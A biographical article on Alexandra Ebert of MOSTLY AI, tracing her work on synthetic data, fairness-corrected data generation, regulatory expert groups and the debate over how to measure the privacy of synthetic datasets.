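# Alexandra Ebert: career at MOSTLY AI and work in AI and data policy

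## Education and the route to MOSTLY AI

Alexandra Ebert specializes in data privacy, responsible AI and synthetic data. Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a model trained on real ones. They are meant to keep the statistical patterns of the real records without describing any real person. Ebert became known as Chief Trust Officer of MOSTLY AI, a Viennese company whose software generates such data. Her last confirmed title, as of October 2025, is Chief AI and Data Democratization Officer at the same company. She and the company use "data democratization" to mean giving many more people access to useful data. She may no longer hold that title, because in June 2026 the Dutch company Syntho announced that it had bought the MOSTLY AI trademark and related assets. The announcement now appears on the *MOSTLY AI* page in the directory of Numeum, a French trade body.

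Privacy law often keeps hospitals, banks and public agencies from sharing records that researchers and AI developers would like to use. Ebert argues that synthetic data would let them share the useful information in those records without exposing the people in them. She is an executive at a company that sells synthetic data, so this is also a sales argument, but organisations with no product to sell have wanted her advice too. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, lists her on its profile page *Alexandra Ebert* as a member of its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. By October 2025 she was also chairing a synthetic data group at the IEEE, the engineers' association, and advising the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

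### From marketing to a thesis on the GDPR

The fullest account of Ebert's early path is *MOSTLY AI*, an October 2025 interview in the electronics trade magazine Electronic Specifier. She began in marketing and economics, then briefly tried software engineering. This left her with a lasting interest in technology, and especially in AI because of how it might affect economies and societies.

Ebert then had to persuade a professor, who taught the fundamentals of the modern technology stack and "a little about AI", to supervise her thesis. She wanted to find out how AI and machine learning would develop in Europe under the EU's then-new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She interviewed many experts and policymakers, and she traces her interest in the ethics of AI to those conversations.

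Her interviewees included a founder of MOSTLY AI, presumably because his company was selling a solution to the problem she was writing about. Electronic Specifier does not name him or explain how the interview led to a job.

The shorter biographies give the same order of events. MOSTLY AI's *Alexandra Ebert*, on the company's own site, says she researched the GDPR's effect on AI in Europe, along with the "economic, societal, and technological consequences", before she joined. IAPP's *Alexandra Ebert*, on the site of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, has nearly the same sentence, and Business Circle's *Alexandra Ebert*, a conference organiser's speaker page, has a shorter version. The shared wording suggests a single text supplied by Ebert or her employer, so the three pages are about as strong as one source. None of them names the university, the degree or the year she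 joined. The details of her education therefore come only from Ebert herself, though nothing in the other accounts contradicts them.

### Why the thesis question mattered

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use this data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. It must also state what it wants the data for, collect no more than that purpose requires, and generally not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose.

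Machine learning favours the opposite approach, because a model usually improves with more records and more varied ones, and often nobody knows which columns will be useful until someone has trained on them. If a bank collects payment records to run current accounts, then wants to train a fraud model on them or lend them to a startup, it has a new purpose and a new legal question. In *Investing in MOSTLY AI, a Synthetic Data Privacy Company*, Ornit Shinar and Avi Arnon of Citi's venture arm write that an office with a promising model may be unable to share its data with a colleague in Germany, or may have to wait six months for approval. The same difficulty is more severe in medicine. SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, made it the subject of a poster for a medical AI symposium in Florence in December 2026.

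As a student, Ebert asked how AI would fare under the new law, a question that had real money and research behind it and that people still debate. *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025) attributes much of the problem to fragmented enforcement of data protection law. It says this makes the rules harder to predict and hurts the EU's competitiveness, with startups hit hardest because they lack the resources to cope. It proposes a stronger European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the national regulators. If the paper is right, part of the problem Ebert was studying came from how the law was enforced rather than from its text.

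MOSTLY AI's business depends on what the law counts as anonymous data, because the GDPR does not apply to such data. Data are anonymous if nobody could identify a person in them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Replacing names with code numbers is not enough if somebody can reverse the replacement. An organisation that anonymises its data to this standard can keep them, share them and train models on them without the GDPR's restrictions.

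It is not fully settled whether synthetic data fall outside the GDPR. Shinar and Arnon, announcing an investment in MOSTLY AI, write that users can be confident the data carry "no legal or security risk". But SYNTHIA titled an April 2026 interview on the legal status of synthetic data in Europe "Navigating the Grey Zone". Whatever the status of the output, the GDPR also applies when a company trains a generator on its customers' records, because the training uses personal data.

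### How synthetic data works

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers. Here are six of them, all invented:

| Name | Age | Postcode | Monthly income (€) | Savings (€) | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 | 1070 | 2,100 | 3,000 | no |
| Boris | 31 | 1020 | 2,900 | 9,000 | no |
| Clara | 38 | 1180 | 3,800 | 21,000 | yes |
| David | 45 | 1180 | 4,300 | 34,000 | yes |
| Eva | 52 | 1020 | 4,600 | 48,000 | yes |
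| Franz | 61 | 1010 | 310,000 | 1,400,000,000 | no |

The bank wants to give the table to an outside analyst. The oldest way to hide people's identities is masking, which means removing their names or replacing them with codes. Masking doesn't protect Franz, because anyone in Vienna could identify him by his savings. It may not protect Clara either. A colleague who knows her age, her postcode and roughly what she earns may find that only one row fits, and can then see her savings. Linking a supposedly anonymous record back to the person it describes is called re-identification. Shinar and Arnon cite research in which four random pieces of information were enough to identify 90% of the people in a credit card database.

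The bank could go further and delete the postcode, income and savings columns. The table would be much safer but nearly useless, since an analyst could learn little more than how many customers of each age have a mortgage. Every column that helps an analyst also helps a snoop, so older anonymisation methods mostly stop snoops by making the data less useful to analysts.

Ebert described the alternative to Electronic Specifier in three steps. First, a generator trains on the original table and learns its structure, including how common each age is, that income tends to rise with age, and that mortgages become common in the late thirties. From payment histories, it would also learn patterns over time, such as rent going out a few days after the salary comes in.

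Second, the generator produces new records from scratch. One common way of doing this is to draw a customer column by column, each draw depending on the ones before. For three of the columns:

P(age, income, mortgage) = P(age) × P(income | age) × P(mortgage | age, income)

The vertical bar means "given". The software draws an age, say 41. It then draws an income from the range typical of 41-year-olds, say €3,900. If 70% of customers with that age and income have a mortgage, it gives this one a mortgage with probability 0.7. Then it starts again with the next customer. A few results might look like this:

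| Age | Postcode | Monthly income (€) | Savings (€) | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1020 | 2,400 | 6,000 | no |
| 41 | 1180 | 3,900 | 26,000 | yes |
| 49 | 1070 | 4,500 | 41,000 | yes |

The 41-year-old in the second row does not exist. Her row is not a disguised copy of a real one, which is the main difference from masking. But if the generator has learned well, an analyst who plots income against age will get nearly the same curve from 100,000 invented customers as from the real ones. The bank can also generate as many invented customers as it likes. Shinar and Arnon mention companies creating millions of profiles to test new banking software before any customer uses it.

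MOSTLY AI's generator is a neural network. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023), which compares the output of many such tools, describes it as "partly pretrained", meaning that some of its training takes place before it is given the customer's data. Michael Platzer, one of the company's founders, submitted an entry to that comparison containing 27,253 records with 24 columns each. Users can also impose fixed rules between columns. This matters because a generator that works purely by probability will occasionally produce an impossible record, such as a 19-year-old who has been a bank's customer for thirty years.

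The third step is to leave out what is unique. Ebert's examples are a billionaire's bank account and a handful of rare medical cases. She lists this step last, but the protection has to apply to what the generator learns, since a model that has learned Franz's €1.4 billion could reproduce it in the synthetic table. The expert groups she later joined deal with how well such protections work.

Suppose the other 99,999 customers have average savings of €23,000, and including Franz raises the bank's average to about €37,000. If he is left out, an analyst studying mortgages will never notice, but one estimating the bank's total deposits will be short by more than a third.

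This is a reason to be careful with the figure in the interview that synthetic data preserve "around 99.5% of the information". The figure is given without a measure, and it depends a great deal on what is being measured. It may be fair for the broad patterns in a large table, but it would be badly wrong for deposits at Franz's bank.

The third step is also in some tension with a complaint Ebert makes later in the same interview. She says outdated anonymisation removes minorities and edge cases, so organisations no longer see who their customers or citizens are, but her own method drops edge cases too. The difference is probably one of degree. A minority of two thousand customers leaves a pattern that a generator can learn, whereas deleting the column that identifies them loses the whole group. That advantage is not much help to someone studying a disease with five patients. SYNTHIA's *Policy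 Makers* page does include rare conditions and small subgroups among the uses of synthetic data, provided somebody actively checks for bias and representativeness, and it cautions that such data are "not inherently 'risk-free'".

According to Shinar and Arnon, MOSTLY AI let its customers choose how to balance privacy and accuracy. A customer sharing data with an outside party could set the privacy level higher and accept records that were slightly less similar to the originals. An internal team could ask for a closer match.

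### The company she joined

Klaudius Kalcher, Michael Platzer and Roland Boubela, three Austrian data scientists, founded MOSTLY AI in Vienna in 2017, the year before the GDPR began to apply. In 2020 the company raised $5 million (about €4.4 million) from the venture capital firm Earlybird, which led the round, and existing investors Push Ventures and 42CAP. Platzer, then chief executive, told Silicon Canals in *Austrian disruptive data privacy startup Mostly AI bags €4.4M* that the money would pay for more engineers and salespeople in Europe and the United States, and that a cloud version of the product was coming.

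MOSTLY AI raised $25 million in January 2022, five times as much as in the earlier round, according to Founder Lodge's funding database entry, *MOSTLY AI*. Citi's venture arm also invested. Tobias Hann, a former consultant, had taken over as chief executive by the time Shinar and Arnon announced the round. In October 2025, Electronic Specifier still called MOSTLY AI one of Austria's best-funded startups.

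The early customers included the telecoms group Telefónica, Erste Group Bank, the City of Vienna and one of the five largest insurers in the United States. They all held a great deal of personal data and had a lot to lose from mishandling it. Before their engineers could train a generator, someone had to persuade the privacy officers and often consider how a regulator would see it. Ebert had written her thesis on privacy law and interviewed policymakers about it, and as Chief Trust Officer she dealt with both privacy officers and regulators.

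## Chief Trust Officer: duties, fairness research and teaching

According to her IAPP biography, Ebert sat on MOSTLY AI's executive leadership team as Chief Trust Officer. She worked on public policy for synthetic data and ethical AI, and dealt with privacy specialists, regulators, the media and customers for the company. Her biographies don't give the date she took the title, but she used it in a submission to the White House science office on 8 July 2022. The financial technology conference Money20/20 still listed her with that title for a session on 28 October 2024.

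Ebert explained synthetic data both to officials who might write rules for it and to companies that might buy it. These two tasks overlapped closely in a submission to the White House science office, which had asked for advice on technologies that protect privacy while people use data. *MOSTLY AI Response to the Request for Information on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Ebert and Platzer, 2022) mostly made proposals that a campaigner with no commercial interest could also have made. It suggested research into how these technologies would affect society, a national privacy law guided by the GDPR's strict definition of anonymous data, and competitions open to both open-source and commercial software. It also called for outsiders to be able to test algorithms for unfairness.

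But they proposed that future laws make companies give those outside testers representative data samples, with the word "synthetic" in brackets. Such a law would bring business to anyone selling synthetic data. They introduced their employer as "the global leader in structured synthetic data" and criticized competing technologies, such as encryption-based methods, which they thought unsuitable for sharing data widely with people. They also acknowledged that synthetic data lacked accepted tests of accuracy and privacy, that some products were neither accurate nor private, and that very large datasets took a lot of computing power.

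### The fairness paper

Ebert wrote *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* with Paul Tiwald of MOSTLY AI and Daniel Soukup. ICLR is one of the main machine learning conferences, and its *Break + Posters* (2021) lists the paper in a poster session of the Synthetic Data Generation workshop, held online on 7 May 2021. According to the workshop's *Call for Papers*, submissions could be at most four pages long, and the workshop had no formal proceedings. Reviewers did select the paper, but several of the biographies call it "an ICLR paper", and "an ICLR workshop paper" would be more accurate.

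A good synthetic data generator copies the unfairness in its training data along with everything else. If a bank has lent less to women, its synthetic customers will show the same pattern, and so will a lending model trained on them. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021), Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup name three points at which a developer can correct this: in the data, during the model's training, or afterwards by adjusting the model's decisions. They correct the data, producing fair synthetic data, in which a chosen outcome no longer depends on a protected attribute such as sex.

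MOSTLY AI explained the commercial appeal with a hypothetical company that hires a startup to build a predictive model. The company gives the startup data that are already private and fair, the startup builds the model with its ordinary tools, and the company then runs it on real customers. Nobody at the startup needs to know how to correct bias. By November 2022, Ebert was making a much broader claim, writing in a speaker profile for an event held by the law firm Wolf Theiss that "Responsible AI rests upon synthetic data". This is hard to reconcile with her own paper, which lists two ways to correct bias without changing the data.

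The method adds one term to the generator's training. Normally, training reduces a single number, the accuracy loss, which measures how far the generator's output is from the statistics of the real records. Tiwald and colleagues added a penalty for inequality:

total loss = accuracy loss + w × gap between the groups

They tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women with a high income, and the software measures it on every small batch of records during training. When the weight w is zero, the generator reproduces the gap in the data, and higher values sacrifice more accuracy to close the gap.

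In the original data 30.79% of men and 10.96% of women had high incomes. In the synthetic data the figures were 25% and 22%, averaged over 50 separate runs. For 200 men and 100 women, roughly the mix in the census data, that works out as follows:

| | High-earning men (of 200) | High-earning women (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 62 | 11 | 73 |
| Fair synthetic data | 50 | 22 | 72 |
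| Exact equality | 49 | 24 | 73 |

The number of high earners hardly changes. The generator has in effect moved about a dozen high incomes from men to women.

A common rule of thumb is that the lower group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher group's. The paper reports that this ratio rose from 0.33 in the original data, which fails the test, to 0.88 in the corrected synthetic data, which passes. The 0.33 comes from heavy rounding, and the exact percentages give 0.36, which still fails.

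Tiwald and colleagues report that the other relationships between columns stayed close to the original. The synthetic women therefore have much the same occupations and education as the real women, but higher incomes. A company training a model may want this, but an economist studying the pay gap would need the original data, because the generator has removed most of the gap.

### Proxies and combined groups

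Deleting the column for sex doesn't work well, though it would be simpler, because other columns, called proxies, reveal it. Someone who knows a person's car, phone and clothes shops can often guess their sex, and an algorithm can do the same with less obvious clues.

To test whether their method could handle proxies, Tiwald and colleagues added an artificial column that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. They then trained the generator to equalise income by sex, without reference to the new column. In the generated data, the column still predicted sex, but its link to income had fallen almost to the level of noise. A proxy that strong could hardly have kept its link to income without bringing back the gap between men and women. The test provides less evidence about weak proxies, or about many columns that reveal someone's sex only in combination.

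Correcting for sex and race together is harder. Take four groups of equal size, with invented shares of high earners:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 10% |
| Women | 10% | 40% |

Men and women both average 25%, and so do white and Black people. A generator that checked sex and race separately would find nothing to correct, although Black men and white women do very badly. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Tiwald and colleagues avoided it by comparing all four groups at once, which brought the shares much closer together but did not make them equal. They suggest a higher w would narrow the remaining difference but reduce accuracy further.

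### What the correction costs

The paper also tests whether fair data produce fair models. The researchers trained a simple model, logistic regression, to predict who had a high income, once on the original data and once on the fair synthetic data, and tested both versions on real records they had held back. The model trained on fair data gave men and women similar scores without any adjustment to the model itself.

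Its accuracy was 84.1%, against 85.5% for the model trained on the original data. Tiwald and colleagues call this kind of result "very competitive", but accuracy is a weak test here because a model that classed everyone as a low earner would be right about 76% of the time. The F1 score, which reflects how well a model picks out the high earners, fell substantially, from 67.0% to 59.8%. Some of that loss is inevitable, since the held-back records still contain the income gap and a model that ignores the gap will get some of them wrong.

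### When equal outcomes are unfair

The main objection to the method is that two groups may really differ in what the model is supposed to judge. MOSTLY AI explained this well in its own blog series with the writer David Weinberger's example of a factory that sorts tomatoes for spaghetti sauce.

Suppose a delivery contains 800 red tomatoes and 200 yellow ones. Yellow tomatoes rot faster, so 10% of the red and 20% of the yellow have gone bad (these rates are invented). A perfect sorter accepts 720 red and 160 yellow tomatoes, 880 in all. This violates statistical parity, the rule that both groups should have the same rate of good outcomes, because the sorter accepts 90% of the red tomatoes and only 80% of the yellow. To accept 88% of each colour instead, the factory must take 704 red and 176 yellow, which means putting 16 rotten yellow tomatoes in the sauce and throwing away 16 good red ones.

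One alternative is to equalise mistakes instead of outcomes. Under a rule called equalised odds, a fresh tomato has the same chance of being thrown away whatever its colour, and a rotten one has the same chance of being kept. The perfect sorter passes this test, but applying it requires knowing which tomatoes were rotten. With people, the record of who was a good borrower or employee may come from the same biased decisions that the model is meant to improve on, in which case equalising the mistakes leaves the bias in place. Statistical parity avoids that problem by ignoring the record, so it also ignores any real difference between groups.

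The company's work on Compas, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why the choice matters. In the original data, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had high scores. Ebert and Soukup reported in the last post of the series that the shares in their synthetic version were 49% and 48%. The best-known complaint about Compas, from the news organisation ProPublica, was about its errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, as MOSTLY AI had explained in its opening post. Equal shares of high scores don't guarantee equal error rates, so the correction may not have fixed the problem ProPublica found.

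Ebert and Soukup conceded much of this. They wrote that statistical parity reduces accuracy more than other definitions of fairness do, and that it was not designed for cases with both a prediction and a true answer. It also compares groups, so it can treat two similar individuals differently. They reported that equalised odds had also worked when they tried it, but left the details for a later article. They concluded that no definition of fairness suits every case.

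The company was less careful in its promotional posts. In 2021 it announced that models trained on fair synthetic data "will be fair by design". When *MIT Technology Review* quoted a computer scientist who warned that balanced data do not automatically produce fair AI, the company agreed and added that this was "exactly why you need synthetic data".

Two years later, three of Ebert's colleagues, Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), took up the warning in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*. They wrote that fair data do not always produce fair models. A lending model usually gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank chooses a cut-off. Men and women may be approved at equal rates with a cut-off of 0.5 but at very different rates with a cut-off of 0.7. The researchers wanted equal rates at every cut-off.

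They also moved the correction to a later stage. The generator trains as usual, and the software then works out each synthetic woman's probability of a high income and shifts these probabilities until their distribution matches the men's. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how far they move:

new probability = λ × fully corrected probability + (1 − λ) × original probability

If a woman's original probability is 10% and the fully corrected one is 30%, a λ of 0.5 gives her 20%. The user can change λ without training the generator again, which the 2021 method did not allow. These are the results on the Adult data for XGBoost, one of the four types of model they tested:

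| Training data | Average gap between men and women | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.929 |
| Synthetic, no correction | 0.198 | 0.920 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. Making the data synthetic lowered AUC by about 0.009, and the full fairness correction lowered it by another 0.031. A second test, on Dutch census data, showed a similar pattern. Krchova and colleagues put the largest fall in AUC at 5 percentage points, but their results for one model on the Dutch data show a fall of about 6, from 0.892 to 0.831.

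The new method also raises women to the men's level instead of moving both groups towards the average, so the synthetic population has more high earners than the real one. It still equalises outcomes, so the tomato problem remains. Krchova and colleagues chose statistical parity partly because a generator can control it without feedback from models later trained on its data. This is convenient for a company selling data, but it is no reason to think statistical parity is the right definition of fairness for a particular bank or court.

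### Blog, podcast and courses

The fairness series came out in 2020 as five posts, published from Monday to Friday of a single week, on why bias matters, where it comes from, how to define fairness and how to make fair synthetic data. Ebert and Soukup are named as co-authors of the last two, so she was at MOSTLY AI by 2020. The series is good teaching material, with concrete cases and downloadable datasets, and it is also marketing. In the opening post, the company warns business leaders that a biased algorithm could drive away customers, and by Thursday it was presenting its own software as the remedy. According to her biographies, *Forbes*, *IEEE Spectrum* and the AI researcher Andrew Ng featured the series.

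Ebert was hosting The Data Democratization Podcast by November 2022. Her guests included regulators, policy experts and, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, senior executives from some of the largest banks. Banks were also among MOSTLY AI's main customers. The session at Money20/20 in October 2024 had the same name as the podcast.

NVIDIA's developer site has one undated article by her on using synthetic data to explain how AI models reach their decisions. She spoke about privacy-enhancing technologies at IAPP's Global Privacy Summit in 2022 and later joined two lawyers for an IAPP web conference on data bias. TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, lists her as a speaker in its digital humanism programme but gives no lecture title or date.

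Her largest audience is probably on LinkedIn Learning, where she teaches a course on synthetic data. Riva Media, a speakers' agency that earns money from her bookings, credits her with more than 185,000 learners but doesn't say whether they all finished the course or some only opened it. In January 2024 she also had a course forthcoming at DataCamp, an online school for data skills, according to *Building Trustworthy AI with Alexandra Ebert, Chief Trust Officer at MOSTLY AI*, an episode of the school's podcast, DataFramed.

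### The Forbes listing

DataFramed also introduced Ebert as a member of the *Forbes* "30 Under 30", a list of notable people under 30. The OECD profile also mentions this. *Forbes* publishes several such lists, and neither source gives the year or specifies which one.

The German-language edition of *Forbes* seems the most likely to have listed her, since she worked in Vienna. It has had its own list since 2016, with 30 places each for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In 2022 there were about 1,700 applications and nominations for the 90 places, according to Human Technology's *Cluster member Katharina Feiertag among the “Forbes 30 Under 30” from Austria* (2022). *Forbes* also has a list for Europe as a whole, so the edition remains unconfirmed. The year is also unconfirmed, but it was no later than January 2024, when DataFramed mentioned the listing. Her Wolf Theiss profile of November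 2022 doesn't mention it, possibly because she had not yet been listed or because the profile was short.

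## Expert groups: the IEEE, the OECD and the UK financial regulator

Ebert has served on three panels of outside experts, one each at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the OECD and the IEEE, and she chairs the IEEE panel. All three organisations have published her name themselves, so the evidence for these roles is stronger than for most of her biography.

### The Financial Conduct Authority

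In early 2023 the FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, advertised for members of a new Synthetic Data Expert Group. The group would identify uses of synthetic data in finance and clarify the open questions, according to the FCA's *Expression of interest for Synthetic Data Expert Group*. That March the FCA appointed Ebert and the other members after a competitive process. Both of the group's reports list her name and her company's.

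The first report, the FCA's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services*, came out in March 2024 and described six uses. In one, a payment network generated artificial cross-border payments so that researchers could look for money laundering that no single bank can see. The network checked privacy partly by measuring how far the synthetic payments were from the real ones. The FCA group said that such measures alone are "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns". It also warned that two synthetic datasets made from the same records reveal more together than either does alone, so each new release may add to the risk.

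The FCA said that some of the group's members came from consumer groups, but the first report names 20 people and lists none of them under a consumer group. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2024), a statutory body that represents consumers in financial policy, told the group that the consumer voice was "critical to this debate".

The second report, the FCA's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), was about governance. The members advised firms to keep a record of every decision, to try attacking their own data, and to combine several privacy measures because no single measure works in every case. In a 2022 FCA consultation, 31% of respondents asked the regulator for guidelines, standards or governance frameworks. The group did not provide these, and both of its reports carry a notice that they are not guidance and do not represent the FCA's views.

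The group ended with that report in August 2025. In October, Electronic Specifier wrote that Ebert "advises the UK's FCA". This was probably out of date, since she has no other documented role there.

### The OECD

The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy in early 2024. The privacy association IAPP reported the launch on 21 February in *OECD launches group focused on AI, data, privacy collaborations* (2024). According to the OECD's *AI, Data & Privacy*, specialists in AI policy and in privacy had worked separately at the OECD for years, and the group brings them together with people from industry, civil society and universities. Ebert's OECD profile lists her under the business category. It doesn't give the date she joined, but she cannot have joined before 2024.

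The group only advises. The OECD Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes the decisions, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The OECD also published a report on the group's subject, *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024). The listed author is the OECD, so Ebert's membership is not evidence that she wrote any of it.

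### Europe and the smaller roles

Ebert's MOSTLY AI biography on the OECD site says that she advises "EU & UK regulators". Her work with the FCA explains the UK part, but there is no documented role advising EU regulators. The OECD is not an EU body, although the European Commission takes part in it, and the IEEE has its headquarters in New York. Her MOSTLY AI biography for the data protection conference CPDP mentions "regulators" without naming any in the EU, and Britain's privacy regulator organised the panel listed there. She may well have advised EU officials informally, without an appointment.

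Her biographies also mention the Women in Data Executive Forum and the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, but give no dates or duties. Any role at another initiative, #humanAIze, is unconfirmed.

### The IEEE white paper

The IEEE's Industry Connections programme lets companies, researchers and regulators discuss a new technology before anyone writes a standard for it. Ebert chairs its synthetic data group, and her speaker profile in Wolf Theiss' *The Future of Sustainable Data* also lists this role. None of her biographies gives the date she became chair. The group appears to have begun in 2021, based on its reference number, IC21-013.

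The group's web page, IEEE SA's *Synthetic Data*, promised a proposal for a standard on privacy and accuracy. It also claimed that synthetic data generated with appropriate privacy mechanisms are "fully anonymous and impossible to re-identify".

The group's white paper, *Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), is much more careful. It was published on 9 October 2025 and has thirteen authors, with Ebert as chair and Aldo Maurizio Lamberti as vice chair. *Toward Practical Anonymity* sets out to tell businesses when a synthetic dataset is private enough to use, and concludes that no universal formula exists and each case needs its own assessment. It says that treating data as anonymous merely because they are synthetic is "almost certainly not accurate". Even the trained generator may count as personal data if someone could extract real people's details from it.

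They separate four risks, the first three of which come from a 2014 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities. In terms of the invented Viennese bank, they are:

- Singling out: an attacker uses the synthetic table to find a combination of details that fits only one real customer.
- Linkability: the attacker connects records about the same customer in two different datasets.
- Attribute inference: the attacker knows Clara's age and postcode and works out her savings.
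- Membership inference: the attacker learns that Clara's record was in the training data. This matters little at a large bank but a great deal if the data come from an HIV clinic.

Each risk grows with the attacker's access. Someone who can run the generator can do more than someone who has only the finished table, and someone who can inspect the generator's internal settings can do more still. Boudewijn and colleagues advise testing against several kinds of strong but realistic attacker.

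They are sceptical of distance measures because it is unclear what a given distance means for any real person. They prefer simulated attacks, but admit that these cannot rule out a cleverer attack that nobody has tried. They single out Anonymeter, which measures the first three risks, and a family of measures based on the correct attribution probability (CAP).

Two of the thirteen authors were recommending their own work, since Matteo Giomi helped create Anonymeter and Mark Elliot helped develop CAP. But Anonymeter comes from Statice, a competitor of MOSTLY AI, and the French data protection authority gave the tool a favourable opinion in 2023. MOSTLY AI relied on distance measures, so on this point, at least, the advice Ebert endorsed did not favour her employer.

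### CAP on a small example

Suppose a colleague of Clara and Boris knows their ages, postcodes and rough incomes, and wants to know whether they have missed a loan payment. The colleague looks up the synthetic customers who match those details and counts how many give the right answer:

CAP = matches with the correct answer ÷ all matches

A variant, differential CAP, compares the result with what the colleague could have guessed from the overall rate of missed payments, which here is 10% of all customers (all the figures are invented).

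| | Clara | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | yes | no |
| Matching synthetic customers | 5 | 20 |
| Matches with the correct answer | 3 | 19 |
| CAP | 60% | 95% |
| Correct without the synthetic data | 10% | 90% |
| Gain | 50 points | 5 points |

The colleague is more likely to be right about Boris but has learned almost nothing, because most people pay on time. Clara has lost much more privacy than Boris. An average over the two would hide this difference, and Boudewijn and colleagues warn that a single score for a whole dataset can conceal leaks affecting one group.

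CAP alone does not show whether the generator leaked Clara's record. If 60% of real customers like her have missed a payment, a generator trained without her record would give the same result. Membership inference tests are designed to detect whether including her record changed the output.

### Advice to companies

Boudewijn and colleagues want companies to govern synthetic data much as they govern other sensitive data. Before training a generator, a company should assess the privacy risk and check that it has legal grounds to use the records. It should then keep an inventory of each synthetic dataset's source, method, privacy settings and purpose, and retest the data as attacks improve. If it buys the software, it should also examine the vendor.

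They also suggest a "fast track" through existing approval procedures, because heavy rules could push companies back to using real records. This would help companies that sell synthetic data. The advice is still reasonable where a company would probably use real records otherwise, but less so where it would have shared nothing.

### Can distance show that data are private?

The best-known distance measure is distance to closest record (DCR). For each synthetic record, the software finds the most similar real record in the training data and measures how different the two are. It does the same for a holdout, a set of real records that the generator never saw. The usual test looks at the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of records fall:

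pass if the synthetic 5th percentile ≥ the holdout 5th percentile

The idea is that synthetic customers should be no closer to the training data than other real customers are. But suppose a table of 1,000 synthetic customers includes Franz, the billionaire, with his age changed from 61 to 62. The 5th percentile of the distances is roughly the 50th smallest, so one near-copy hardly changes it, and the table can pass.

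In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed twelve synthetic data companies and found that most used such metrics. MOSTLY AI and Syntho, which later bought MOSTLY AI's brand, both used DCR together with a count of identical records and a ratio of the distances to the two nearest records. In experiments on five other generators, they reconstructed 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records. The attacker needed access to both the generator and the privacy scores, so an insider at the bank might be able to do this, but somebody who received only a finished table could not.

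In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues generated more than 10,000 datasets from nine combinations of generator and data. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed the distance tests. They then tried to tell whether particular people had been in the training data, without giving their attackers the scores. They measured success by AUC, which here is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With one generator, they attacked all 1,000 people in a sample of the Adult census data and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

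Their clearest case is a person whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands", the only such entry in the dataset. When the generator CTGAN trained on that record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained the country, compared with none when it trained without the record. Anyone who saw the country could therefore infer that the person had been in the training data, even though every dataset had passed. DCR did not detect this because it weighs all the columns together, so one revealing value makes little difference.

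To attack each target, the researchers trained 1,000 generators of their own on similar data, which is more work than most curious colleagues would do. They also did not test MOSTLY AI's generator.

### The developers' reply

MOSTLY AI researchers Sidorenko and Tiwald tested distance to closest record (DCR) themselves in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025). They accept that DCR can miss subtler leaks, but defend it as a check that takes little computation and catches a generator that has started copying its training data. Yao and colleagues agree that it detects the most severe cases. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), a review of the field, still calls DCR "easily interpretable".

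The company's main defence is that its software removes rare values before training. It replaces any category that appears fewer than about five to eight times, so "Holland-Netherlands" would have disappeared. It also cuts extreme numbers down to roughly the fifth to eighth highest value, which would have reduced Franz's €1.4 billion. This is the third step that Ebert described to Electronic Specifier.

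Sidorenko and Tiwald attacked the records of two especially unusual people in the Adult data. Without the protection for rare values, their best attack had an AUC of 0.635 and was right about 60% of the time. The protection lowered that attack's AUC to 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that the protection works, but two people in one dataset are too few to establish how safe the software is in general. The testers chose the two using a score meant to find the most vulnerable records, and Yao and colleagues found that this score misses many such records. The testers also worked for the company. The company has published the code, so independent researchers could repeat the test on more people.

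Testing more people can hide a leak if the results are averaged. *CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on another method of generating synthetic data, reports membership tests on 3,000 people alongside DCR. As a check, the researchers passed off 900 real training records as synthetic. Looking for exact matches gave the attacker an advantage of only 0.098, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The average was low because most of the people tested were not in those 900 records, even though the leak was total for those who were.

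### Guarantees or tests?

Ganev and De Cristofaro want companies to rely on differential privacy instead. This method adds random noise during training so that no single person can affect the result much. In its simplest form the guarantee is:

P(result with Clara's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, including Clara's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. This limit holds against every attacker, including those nobody has foreseen. MOSTLY AI added differential privacy as an option in November 2024, and in Sidorenko and Tiwald's test at ε = 1, every attack performed close to guessing. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that publishing exact distance scores alongside the data, as some companies do, breaks the guarantee because the scores are calculated from the real records without added noise.

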